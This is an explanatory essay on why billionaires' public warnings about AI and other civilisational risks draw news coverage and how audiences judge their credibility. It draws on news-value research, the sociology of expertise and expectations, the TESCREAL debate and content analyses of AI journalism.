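# Billionaires' warnings about civilisational risk: how they gain attention and how their credibility is judged

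## Who gives these warnings and what has to be explained

Several of the richest people in technology have publicly warned that artificial intelligence (AI), a pandemic or falling birth rates could ruin or end civilisation. Their warnings tend to get more news coverage than specialists' warnings do. Some listeners treat the billionaires' warnings as testimony from people close to the technology, others treat them as advertising, and quite a few seem to treat them as both.

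In March 2025 Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla, the rocket company SpaceX and the AI company xAI, appeared on *Verdict with Ted Cruz*, a podcast that Senator Cruz and his co-host Ben Ferguson recorded at the White House. After a long discussion of waste in the federal government, Cruz brought up Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, and asked how real the prospect of killer robots annihilating humanity was. Damian Reilly, writing in *The Spectator*, quoted Musk's answer as "20 per cent likely, maybe 10 per cent", within five to ten years. (The Singju Post's transcript has only "Likely, maybe 10%" and gives the period as ten years.) Musk then called the glass 80 to 90 per cent full, because he thought extreme prosperity for all was about 80 per cent likely.

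The exchange takes up a few lines of a long interview, but the podcast's producers put "Killer Robots" in the episode's title. Cruz repeated the figure on the television talk show *The View* eighteen months later. The headline of Creepy Catalog's *Ted Cruz Went on ‘The View’* gave the 20 per cent but not the 10. The article also had Musk saying he preferred American killer robots to Chinese ones, a remark The Singju Post's transcript attributes to the interviewer.

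Why did anyone report a guess that a businessman made in passing on a podcast? Did hearing it change what anybody believes or wants governments to do? And is his estimate of 10 to 20 per cent reasonable?

Answering one of these questions does little to answer the other two. Musk's fame could fully explain the coverage, and the figure could still be about right. An audience could also ignore a well-founded warning from a man it dislikes. People still confuse the questions, most often by treating a speaker's motive as proof that the claim is false. Musk sells AI, which is a reason to check his claim but doesn't show that he invented the danger. The questions also require different evidence. Counts of news stories measure coverage, experiments that change the name attached to a statement test persuasion, and judging whether the figure is right requires evidence about AI.

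### The terms

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A *civilisational risk* is a risk that organised society collapses or suffers lasting, crippling damage. Existential risks are one kind of civilisational risk. A pandemic that killed a third of humanity and brought down most governments would be a civilisational disaster, but it would not be an existential one if the survivors rebuilt within a few centuries.

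Speakers often leave it unclear which of these they mean. Cruz asked about annihilation, which is plainly existential. The previous October, at a conference in Riyadh, Musk had given the same 10 to 20 per cent as the chance that AI "goes bad" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024), which could mean something much less severe than everyone dying.

People who work on AI use the informal term *p(doom)* for someone's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, at the AI company Anthropic. He put his p(doom) at more than 10 per cent within the next decade, according to Fortune (2026). Despite its mathematical notation, p(doom) is not a well-defined quantity, and two people who give the same figure may disagree about what counts as doom and about the deadline. Other speakers warn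 without giving odds. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood", and allowed that AI might advance much more slowly than he imagined.

*Amplification* is the extra reach a statement gains from news coverage, social media ranking systems, paid promotion or other people repeating it. Cruz's appearance on *The View* and the articles about it amplified Musk's figure.

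*Source credibility* is how far an audience believes a speaker to be competent and honest on a subject. People may see one of these qualities in a speaker but doubt the other. Someone may think that Amodei understands AI better than almost anybody in politics and also suspect him of talking up his product. The same person might trust Bill Gates to say what he thinks while doubting that he follows the research closely. Source credibility depends on what the audience believes, so a speaker can be highly credible and still be wrong.

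### Five kinds of speaker

Gates co-founded Microsoft and now works mainly in philanthropy. Forbes put his fortune at $108 billion in March 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Forbes reveals world's richest people of 2026* (2026). He runs no AI company, which makes him a relative outsider, but Fortune (2023) noted that he had worked with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, since 2016, and that Microsoft had since invested $13 billion in it.

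Musk is the wealthy competitor. He helped to found OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and set up xAI as a rival in 2023. When he gave his odds in Riyadh, he was raising billions of dollars for xAI to develop the technology he was warning about. Forbes put his fortune at $890 billion on 1 December 2026, the largest in the world, according to Nairametrics' *Top 10 richest people in the world as of December 2026* (2026).

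Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei of Anthropic are wealthy heads of AI laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models. Forbes estimated Altman's fortune at $3.5 billion in September 2026 and said that he held no shares in OpenAI; Infobae's *Patriminio neto de Sam Altman en septiembre de 2026* (2026) traced it to investments such as the payments company Stripe, the discussion site Reddit and the nuclear fusion company Helion. Amodei's wealth is nearly all Anthropic stock, and Forbes estimated it at $15.5 billion on the same September day. Anthropic began trading on the stock market in November, and Bloomberg valued each founder's fortune at about $24 billion at the close of the first day, according to Sloan's *Anthropic founders' combined wealth jumps to $166 bn after record IPO*. A one-day fall of 9.1 per cent then reduced Amodei's fortune to about $21.8 billion, by the Bloomberg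 estimate in International Business Times Australia's *Dario Amodei Net Worth*.

Jacob Coxon is the employee without a fortune. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he resigned from his research post at Anthropic in September 2026, two months before any of his equity would have vested, with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* later relayed an estimate that the typical worker at the company could be worth more than $40 million after the share sale. The estimate gives a sense of scale but doesn't show what Coxon himself gave up.

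The scientist Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that underlies today's AI systems. He left Google in 2023 and began to warn about superintelligent systems, and he accuses the industry of chasing short-term profit at the expense of safety, according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk's 4 court words just changed the AI debate*.

On current estimates, Musk, Gates, Altman and Amodei are billionaires, and Coxon and Hinton are not. Estimates for Amodei vary by several billion dollars with the date and the share price, but he is a billionaire on any of them. The four men's wealth varies widely, with Musk's fortune roughly 250 times Altman's. Altman and Amodei both signed a statement about extinction in May 2023, before Forbes first counted either as a billionaire (Altman in 2024, and Amodei in January 2025 at about $1.2 billion). Their billions therefore can't explain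 why they signed. A financial interest still might, since each already ran a company that stood to grow enormously if people believed its technology was powerful enough to threaten extinction.

Comparing the five kinds can help show what money adds. If wealth draws reporters, Gates should get more coverage than Hinton for much the same claim. But Coxon had no fortune, and his resignation post had drawn over 115 million views when Axios interviewed him. He did have Anthropic's name behind him, and two colleagues who still worked there backed him in public. Closeness to the technology may therefore attract some of the attention that people credit to wealth, though one viral post can't show how much.

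### The record since 2014

Hardly anyone outside a few research groups discussed extinction from AI before 2014. These are the main public warnings since then.

- **October 2014:** Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat".
- **December 2014:** The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".
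- **January 2015:** The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter on research priorities for AI.
- **January 2015:** Gates, answering questions on Reddit, sided with Musk and said that he was concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost everything.
- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute published a letter that asked laboratories to pause the training of their largest models.
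- **May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement on extinction.
- **October 2025:** The Future of Life Institute published a statement against building superintelligence.
- **August 2026:** Gates published an essay of nearly 6,000 words that called for urgent action on the risks of AI.
- **September 2026:** Amodei published an essay arguing that AI companies should slow the pace at which they improve their models, and Altman agreed, as Infobae reported.

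The open letters matter more than most speeches because they have fixed texts and lists of signatories. The signatories asked for quite different things in different letters, though journalists often treat the letters as one continuous warning.

| Letter | What the text called for | Some of the signatories |
|---|---|---|
| *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, January 2015 | "Expanded research" to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial" | Musk; Hawking; the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun; Demis Hassabis of the laboratory DeepMind |
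| *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, with a government moratorium if the laboratories would not agree | Musk; Bengio; Russell; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; the historian Yuval Noah Harari |
| *Statement on AI Risk*, May 2023 | That "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war | Hinton; Bengio; Hassabis; Altman; Amodei; Gates |
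| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | A prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support | Hinton; Bengio; Russell; Wozniak; the entrepreneur Richard Branson; Prince Harry; Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump |

The 2015 letter is milder than its reputation. It mentions "potential pitfalls" but not extinction, and LeCun signed it, though he has since become one of the best-known critics of such fears. A signature on it is therefore poor evidence of a high p(doom). The pause letter went further and raised the question of whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". That is a civilisational risk in the sense given above, and possibly an existential one. Only the one-sentence statement of May 2023 explicitly calls for reducing the risk of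 extinction.

The four billionaires have not acted as a bloc, at least not since 2023. Gates, Altman and Amodei did not sign the pause letter, and neither did Hinton, who still worked at Google. Gates, Altman and Amodei did sign the extinction statement, which contained no specific request to any company, but Musk's name was missing when the Center for AI Safety released it. None of the four billionaires was among the prominent names that the Future of Life Institute announced with the superintelligence statement.

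### Warnings about other things

A warning about AI need not be about extinction, and Gates is the clearest example. About six weeks after he signed the extinction statement, he published a blog post titled *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, in which he discussed present and near-term harms and set aside the question of a superintelligent system. Fortune overstated his position when it reported that the post dismissed fears that AI could destroy humanity.

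Accounts of his 2026 essay also diverge. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026) described a grave threat to jobs and human life. Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) listed lost jobs, cyber and biological risks, and systems that humans might struggle to control. The headline of Pringle's Fortune article, *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* (2026), named stunted child development, emboldened criminals and vanishing jobs for the young. Criminal Law Library Blog's *Bill Gates on the Turbulent AI Era* stressed that he remains hopeful about medicine, education and agriculture. Each account may be fair to part of a long essay, but someone who read only one would get a different idea of what Gates fears depending on which it was. Loss of control over AI could be an existential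 risk, but fewer jobs for young people, though bad, would not be.

Every item in the chronology is about AI, but these speakers have warned about other risks too. Gates warned about pandemics years before Covid-19, and Musk has long said that falling birth rates threaten civilisation. Musk also argues for a self-sustaining city on Mars, so that humanity would survive a catastrophe on Earth. He made that case to Cruz in *Part 2* of the same interview, where he also discussed Starship, the rocket SpaceX is developing to take people there.

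## Why a rich person's warning becomes news

Musk's odds reached a wide public because editors thought them worth printing. Media researchers have studied editors' choices for sixty years, and their work offers the simplest explanation of the coverage billionaires get. Sociologists have proposed three others. Journalists and officials may mistake eminence for expertise. Predictions of a momentous future may attract anyone who stands to gain or lose from that future. Rich technologists may share a worldview in which the end of civilisation is a natural topic. All of these explanations could be partly true, so it helps to ask what evidence would count against each.

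### What editors choose

*The Structure of Foreign News* (1965), by the peace researchers Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge, examines how four Norwegian newspapers covered crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. It lists twelve factors that make an event more likely to become news. Five fit a billionaire's warning well: it involves an elite person, it concerns an individual rather than a slow process, and it is negative, unexpected and clear. Galtung and Ruge also thought that the factors add up, and that an event's strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

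Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill tested the list against more than a thousand stories in three British newspapers and proposed their own in 2001. They separated the "power elite" from "celebrity" and kept bad news and surprise. In 2017 they added conflict and "shareability", meaning how likely people are to share a story on social media. Wealth appears on none of these lists. It presumably makes people newsworthy indirectly, by making them powerful or famous, and Musk is both.

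One article from 2014 comes close to a natural experiment. *The Independent* published a piece on the dangers of AI by Hawking, Stuart Russell and two other physicists, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, was the only AI researcher among the four. The sociologist of technology Vassilis Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, noted that the title carried Hawking's name. All four men had signed the same text, so what they wrote can't explain why one of them got top billing. (Hawking was also the first-listed author, which may account for some of it.)

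Eminence in another field seems to be enough to get a warning noticed, even without great wealth. Stephen Hawking was not a billionaire, and Henry Kissinger did not owe his fame to money. In 2018 Kissinger, a former US secretary of state, wrote in *The Atlantic* that human society was unprepared for AI. Several AI researchers mocked him, including Oren Etzioni, who asked whether Kissinger would like to hear his thoughts on the Vietnam War. But Jim Mattis, then the US defence secretary, took notice of the article, and Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, recommended it to her followers.

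All this research drew its lists of factors from stories that newspapers printed. Nobody looked at the stories editors rejected, so the lists can't show that any one factor got a story published. They are also so long that nearly every published story fits something on them. A fairer test would compare the coverage of a billionaire and an unknown specialist who made the same claim in the same week. If the specialist got as much space, that would suggest elite status has little effect on coverage.

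Coxon was not famous before his resignation post, but it offered surprise, conflict and a dramatic personal act, which by Galtung and Ruge's account could make up for his lack of status. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University were not celebrities either when they circulated a study in 2013 estimating that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. The paper had almost 9,000 citations by the time Galanos finished the thesis, and people had used it to justify policy. Apparently a precise and alarming number can attract some of the attention that a famous name does, and Musk's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent had both advantages.

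### How one remark becomes fifty stories

In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was an existential risk. The episode shows how coverage multiplies.

The speech was easy to report because the organisers had announced it in advance and filmed it, and the speaker was quotable. A reporter who writes "Musk says AI could destroy civilisation" only has to confirm that Musk said it, while checking whether AI could do so might take months. Other outlets then wrote their own versions from the video or the first reports, which took even less work.

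Within days Rodney Brooks, a roboticist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected in an interview that it made no sense to regulate a danger that nobody could yet foresee. This gave journalists a disagreement to write about. Then Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook called such doomsday talk irresponsible, and Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. The story was now a quarrel between two billionaires, and outlets with no interest in a governors' meeting could run it. Commentators joined in, including Howard, who began *Apocalyptomania* with "Elon Musk is wrong" and then had to repeat the warning to rebut it.

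Suppose three reporters write up a speech like this, thirty websites rewrite their articles, ten more stories cover the objection and the quarrel, and seven columnists give their opinions. Of the people who wrote these fifty articles, only three listened to the speech, and possibly none examined the claim. Anyone who treats each article as a separate judgement that the warning matters will overestimate how seriously journalists took it.

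A specialist's remark could set off the same chain. It differs mainly in being less likely to start a quarrel, because Zuckerberg will answer Musk but probably not a lecturer. Specialists do add conflict once a warning is in the news. In 2023, when the extinction warnings had become a big story, a press article reposted by The Living Library quoted Yann LeCun, then chief scientist at Meta, calling them "preposterously ridiculous". In the same article, Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, gave "Ghost stories are contagious" as her explanation for the coverage.

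Repeated coverage may make an issue seem more important even to readers who don't believe what they read. This influence of news coverage on which issues people think important is called *agenda-setting*. During the 1968 presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most. They compared the answers with the amount of coverage each issue received in the news media serving the town, and published the result in 1972. The two rankings matched almost perfectly, with a correlation above 0.9. But editors might have been following their readers' concerns, so the comparison could not show which influenced the other. In the early 1980s, Shanto Iyengar and colleagues tested whether coverage had an effect by altering the television news that volunteers watched for several days. Viewers who saw extra items on a problem,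 such as weak military defences, came to see it as more important.

The theory predicts that if the press keeps reporting Musk's warnings about AI, people will come to rank AI higher among the problems worth attention, including people who think Musk is talking nonsense. A long surge of coverage with no change in the public's ranking would count against the theory.

### Who counts as an expert

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, asked in 2002 whose opinion should count when a public decision depends on technical knowledge. Researchers had already undermined the older answer, that it should be people with scientific credentials, by finding cases in which people without them knew things the scientists did not. After Chernobyl, for example, Cumbrian sheep farmers understood their own land better than the officials who came to advise them. But if credentials don't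 settle the matter, it is hard to say who counts as an expert.

Collins and Evans based their answer on experience, arguing that people become experts by spending long enough among those who practise a subject. Someone with *contributory expertise* can do the work, while someone with *interactional expertise* can't do it but has learned to talk about it as practitioners do. Collins had spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, and in 2006 he tested himself. He and a physicist both answered technical questions, and nine researchers in the field tried to tell them apart from the answers. Seven could not decide, and two took Collins for the physicist.

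Fame gives a person neither contributory nor interactional expertise. On this account, Amodei, a former AI researcher, has contributory expertise. Altman has run a laboratory for years and may well have interactional expertise, and Musk and Gates may have some too, though a test like Collins's would be better evidence than a list of their companies. But a claim that AI will ruin civilisation is partly about machine learning and partly about how governments, armies and economies would respond. No community has experience of that response, so a contributory expert on neural networks may have little advantage over anyone else in predicting it.

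*Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) applies this line of research to warnings about AI. It compiles a chronology of press statements from 2014 to 2018 in which prominent scientists and entrepreneurs called AI an existential threat, and traces their influence on policy documents from the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos argues that the speakers were undoubted experts in other fields but that their knowledge of AI was "questionable". He also argues that AI experts were largely absent from the debate, and recommends bringing them into policymaking.

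The article's central idea is the *expanding expert*, someone who uses prestige earned in one field to become a spokesperson in another. Hawking fits this description exactly. Musk fits it less well because he made his name in business rather than science, so the article's wider term, *prestigious commentator*, suits him better. The later thesis gives more detail about the period. In 2014 Musk told an interviewer that he put money into AI to keep an eye on it, not for a return. The same year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, in which he argued that a machine much cleverer than people might be impossible to control. Tegmark became president of the Future of Life Institute, and Bostrom had ties to that institute and three others that study such risks. Hawking gave another warning at the opening of one of them, in Cambridge.

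A chronology showing that the warnings came before the documents doesn't prove that the warnings caused them, because officials read books and take advice from specialists as well as reading newspapers. To show influence, a researcher would need a document that cites a warning, or an official who remembers acting on one.

Galanos put the charge of questionable knowledge more bluntly in a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, crediting Hawking and Musk with "little to no AI programming knowledge". That is probably fair, although Collins and Evans would say that programming knowledge is too narrow a test. The usual reply is that AI researchers signed the same letters. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* made that reply in 2018, when it complained that a House of Lords committee had ignored the existential risk. But the letter of January 2015 asked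 only for research, so the signatures on it don't show that anyone shared Musk's fears.

Russell's article with Hawking is better evidence because an AI specialist put his name to the warning itself, as Hinton and Bengio later did with the 2023 extinction statement. The famous speakers may have known little about AI, but the fear they expressed had support inside the field. Galanos treats Russell's part as an alliance between a celebrity and a technical supporter, but Russell may instead have had an argument and needed a co-author whom newspapers would print. The chronology fits both accounts. Galanos's later talk discusses Hinton's role as a commentator on existential risk, so the charge of ignorance is best confined to the speakers of 2014 to 2018.

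The claim that AI experts were absent also needs some qualification, because at least one inquiry heard from them. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) for 24 May lists Stephen Muggleton, who represented the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, among the witnesses. The written evidence it lists includes a submission from four organisations concerned with large-scale risks, including the Future of Life Institute. Five weeks later the committee heard Michael Osborne, a machine learning academic and co-author of the jobs study. However, "overall absence" allows for exceptions, and giving evidence does not mean that these specialists shaped the conclusions.

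LeCun suggested in 2018 that so few specialists spoke up because serious scientists avoid speculating about the distant future to protect their reputations. If he is right, journalists who wanted a quotation about the end of the world had to turn to other people.

The biggest difficulty for Galanos's account of how the warning moved from the press to government is what the government documents concluded. In an October 2016 report on AI, the White House concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. The House of Lords committee wrote in 2018 that the real risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". A 2016 draft report for the European Parliament raised the survival of the species, but the resolution the Parliament adopted the next year kept only the milder point that AI might one day surpass human intellect. Officials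 discussed the warning and mostly set it aside, as one would expect from agenda-setting, since the press can get officials to discuss a subject without persuading them.

The debate about regulation was also not confined to terms set by a few celebrities. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) summarises Bakiner's (2023) analysis of 302 responses to the draft of the EU's AI Act. Different groups described the problem in different ways and disagreed with the lawmakers about what the law should do.

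### Predictions that commit people

The *sociology of expectations* is the study of the effects that predictions about a technology have before anyone knows whether they are true. Sjoerd Bakker and Björn Budde, whose work Galanos uses, distinguish *enactors*, who develop a technology and make promises about it, from *selectors*, such as funding agencies and company managers, who judge which promises are credible and fund those.

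A prediction can gradually commit people to acting on it. An enactor says that something momentous is possible, and a few selectors find it credible and fund it. Others see the money and conclude that something is going on, and rivals invest because staying out seems too risky. Eventually people who privately doubt the prediction have to plan around it because everyone else is doing so. Harro van Lente, one of the founders of this research, called this a promise-requirement cycle, in which an option becomes something people feel obliged to deliver.

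A warning that AI may end civilisation can work in much the same way as a promise that it will abolish drudgery, because both assume that AI will soon be extraordinarily powerful. The warning can lead to new institutes, proposals for laws and money for safety research. It can also attract investors, which is one reason critics call such warnings marketing.

Technology companies invested heavily in AI before there was agreement about its future. Galanos cites a 2017 paper by the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, which estimated that companies such as Google and Baidu had spent $20 billion to $30 billion on AI in 2016. The same paper found forecasts of the 2025 AI market ranging from $644 million to $126 billion, a nearly 200-fold difference. The companies may have been responding to real advances, for instance in image recognition, more than to anyone's predictions.

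Specialists make promises too. Galanos interviewed 25 of them in Britain, mostly about funding and hype. They complained that hype led people to hope for or fear more than the specialists could deliver, but many admitted exaggerating slightly to win grants. A reporter looking for a source with no stake in the matter may therefore not find one at a university.

Distance from the laboratory also affects how sure people are, according to the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. In his *certainty trough*, researchers are quite uncertain because they know how the knowledge was made. People who are committed to the technology but don't do the research are the most certain, and outsiders who distrust the enterprise are uncertain again. This pattern doesn't seem to fit the people warning about AI here very well. Wealthy backers should sound surer than researchers, but Musk went from 20 per cent to 10 in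 a single answer, at least in *The Spectator*'s version, and Amodei wrote in his essay that he wasn't claiming the dangers were even likely. Hinton worked on neural networks for decades and now sounds more worried than either.

In *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) looked at how predictions might narrow political choice. They read 31 English-language texts by well-known technology commentators, nearly all from the year after ChatGPT's release. Thirteen were enthusiastic about AI, ten were catastrophist, five were critical of both camps, and three gave several views. They describe AI as a *mobilising concept*, an idea that people use to bring a future about as well as to describe it. They argue that the texts credit machines with agency and so hide the people who build them. They also argue that the texts' assumptions about time leave less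 room for democratic decisions, since there is little point in voting on whether to have a technology if it is certain to arrive soon.

The researchers interpreted carefully chosen texts, and they acknowledge that short pieces for a general audience leave out nuance. They did not measure whether anyone acted differently after reading one. The wider theory would be in doubt if people widely believed a prediction for years but no money moved and no rule changed, or if the money regularly came first and people made the predictions afterwards to justify it. The history of AI also suggests that the commitment has a limit. In the 1970s the American military's research agency cut its support for academic AI after researchers failed to deliver what they had promised. Warnings may last longer than promises, because when a disaster doesn't happen, people can always say that it is still coming or that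 precautions prevented it.

### Do rich technologists think alike?

Hilke Brockmann, Wiebke Drews and John Torpey tried to measure the worldview of the technology rich in *A class for itself?* (2021). They found verified Twitter accounts for 30 of the 100 richest people in technology, as listed by Forbes. They collected 49,790 tweets from those accounts and the same number from a random sample of American Twitter users, then used software to count words and score the sentiment around them. To compare the technology rich with people who had grown rich in other ways, they examined the letters that Giving Pledge signatories write when promising to give away most of their wealth. They also read 60 mission statements from the tech elite's philanthropic websites.

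The tech elite's tweets were more positive than other people's and emphasised disruption and merit more. Their favourite words included "new" and "great". Unlike ordinary users, they denied a connection between money and democracy. They often said they wanted to make the world a better place, but so did the other very rich people, so a sense of mission may come with great wealth of any kind.

The numbers are large, but they come from only 30 people. The other 70 may differ, staff may have written some of the tweets, and counting words misses irony and context. The researchers also did not count warnings about extinction. They found mostly cheerfulness, in data collected before ChatGPT existed. Still, their results make it plausible that people who think they earned their position by merit feel entitled to speak about humanity's future. That would help explain why billionaires issue warnings,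 but not why newspapers print them.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a much bolder claim about shared beliefs. They coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 and set out the argument in *The TESCREAL bundle*, which the journal *First Monday* published the following year. The letters stand for:

- **transhumanism**, the hope of enhancing human bodies and minds through technology
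- **extropianism**, an early and very optimistic branch of it
- **singularitarianism**, the expectation that machines will outstrip people and transform everything
- **cosmism**, in its modern form a vision of humanity merging with technology and spreading through space
- **rationalism**, here the online community devoted to improving human reasoning
- **effective altruism**, the effort to use evidence to do the most good
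- **longtermism**, the view that people who may live in the far future matter a great deal to what we should do now

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements overlap, descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and dominate AI circles in Silicon Valley. They place "accelerationists", who want AI developed as fast as possible, in the same bundle as "doomers", who expect it to kill everyone. In their account, both groups imagine AI as almost unlimited in power, can use the stakes to justify almost any project, and draw attention away from present harms such as biased algorithms.

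In August 2022 Musk called *What We Owe the Future*, a longtermist book by the philosopher William MacAskill, "a close match for my philosophy". Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, says that academic work on existential risk also combines transhumanism and longtermism with a philosophy of maximising total welfare. He notes that Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk included a failure to reach technological maturity. By that standard, a fair and sustainable society that gave up on advanced technology would count as a catastrophe. This definition is useful to know when a billionaire uses the term. However, Grba's overview is openly hostile, and he infers motives from texts and funding without testing them. He grants that neither existential risk studies nor effective altruism is a single bloc.

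The people described have mostly replied that the bundle doesn't exist. Ozy Brennan, writing in *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism, accused Gebru and Torres of treating separate philosophies as one and of taking thought experiments out of context. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist, although he was said to be in league with them. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, who write from the technoprogressive left, called the thesis a conspiracy theory that lumps together mutually exclusive beliefs. The philosopher Seth Lazar found it highly polemical and said it ignored other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that whether something is polemical is "in the eye of the beholder".

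The replies don't refute the whole thesis, because the movements do share members, donors and favourite books even though they disagree on doctrine. The claim about eugenics is weaker as an explanation of the warnings, since the origin of an idea doesn't explain why a particular person holds it now. Counting both optimists and pessimists as evidence is also a problem. If Musk's fear of AI and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's impatience with such fears fit the bundle equally well, knowing that a man belongs to it doesn't help predict whether he will issue a warning.

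Many people outside the bundle have also given warnings, which counts more directly against the argument. Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, for example, both signed the 2025 statement against building superintelligence, and neither is easily described as a transhumanist.

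## Who gets quoted in the news

If elite status draws reporters, the same few names should appear repeatedly in stories about AI. Researchers can check this by *content analysis*, which means sorting a large set of articles into categories by written rules and counting the articles in each. Several teams have done this for AI and found that reporters quote people from the technology industry, especially senior executives, more than any other group. They also found that warnings about the end of humanity make up only a small part of the coverage.

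### How the counting works

Researchers first choose a sample, such as every article mentioning AI that six news outlets published in eight months. This choice can largely determine the result. Business pages will contain many quotes from chief executives, and a sample of free articles will miss outlets that charge readers.

The next step is *coding*. The researchers write rules, such as "count a person as a source if the article quotes them", and coders apply the rules to each article. The categories may come from earlier research or from the articles themselves. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025), a Virginia Tech thesis, worked out its categories from 300 randomly selected articles from three American newspapers. It arrived at eight *frames*, which are ways of stressing certain aspects of an issue that suggest to readers how to understand it. They include "AI Boom vs. Bubble" and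 "Work and Automation".

Then comes *reliability*, which is whether two people who apply the rules separately get the same answers. A simple percentage can be misleading here. Suppose 10 articles in 100 mention extinction. A lazy coder who marks all hundred "no" will still agree with a careful coder on 90 of them. Researchers therefore often use Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

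Alpha is 1 when coders agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. The lazy coder disagrees with the careful one on 10 per cent of the articles. Chance alone would produce disagreement on about 9.5 per cent, so alpha is slightly below zero.

Coding tens of thousands of articles by hand is slow, so recent studies often use a language model for most of the coding and compare a sample of its answers with human ones. *Recall* is the share of true cases that the model finds, and *precision* is the share of its finds that are correct. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Its maximum is 1.

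A model may classify text poorly even when people agree closely on how to classify it. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) had two of their team sort 1,060 descriptions of harm into categories, and agreement was very high (alpha = 0.97). When OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the same descriptions, its average F1 score across the categories was only 0.60. The researchers checked its apparent mistakes by hand and judged that about 15 per cent of all its labels were plainly wrong, while many of the other apparent mistakes were defensible alternatives. They then reported results only for the six categories in which the model had found at least 70 per cent of the true cases.

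### Britain before ChatGPT

*An Industry-Led Debate*, published in December 2018, provides an early baseline. Brennen, Nielsen and Philip Howard analysed eight months of AI coverage in six British outlets for the study, which they produced for Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. Wolfson College's *Making Robots Public* (2019) lists the outlets as the *Telegraph*, *Mail Online* with the *Daily Mail*, the *Guardian*, *HuffPost*, the BBC and the British edition of *Wired*.

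Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, ranging from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots. Twelve per cent mentioned Musk. He had not yet founded his AI laboratory, xAI, but he did run Tesla, and a mention of him could have been about self-driving cars, a warning or a passing comparison.

The study's best-known figure has circulated in two versions. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), said that 33 per cent of *articles* were based on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior people. The next year the researchers wrote that 33 per cent of *unique sources* came from industry and 17 per cent from academia. The second version is probably right, because the factsheet's summary says that a plurality of sources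 came from industry, and the press release says that industry had nearly twice as many as academia, which fits 33 against 17. The difference matters because an article can have several sources. If each article quoted three people, one of them from industry, the industry's share would be 33 per cent of sources but 100 per cent of articles.

Brennen and his colleagues complained that the coverage often amplified companies' self-interested claims about what AI could do. In 2018 these were mostly claims that AI would solve problems, from cancer to coffee delivery.

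### Which professors reporters call

Academics might be expected to give a more independent view. *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, the Reuters Institute's follow-up study, examined which academics appeared in the news. The researchers used Google Scholar, a database of academic work, to find the 150 most cited AI specialists with university email addresses in Britain and the same number in the United States. They then counted how often 34 British and 80 American outlets mentioned each one between 1980 and September 2019.

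Ten people received 77 per cent of the British mentions, and another ten received 70 per cent of the American ones. More than half of the specialists in each country had never been mentioned, though all were prominent in the field. The researchers found no statistically significant relation between how often other academics cited a person and how often reporters mentioned them.

Ties to industry mattered much more. Only 16 per cent of the specialists had such ties, but they received about 65 per cent of the mentions and 18 per cent of the academic citations. In a statistical model that controlled for citations, field, gender and length of career, specialists with industry ties received about 35 times as many mentions as those without in Britain, and 21 times as many in the United States. The researchers warned that these estimates were very uncertain, and that prominence might have led to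 the ties, since technology companies were hiring academics who were already well known.

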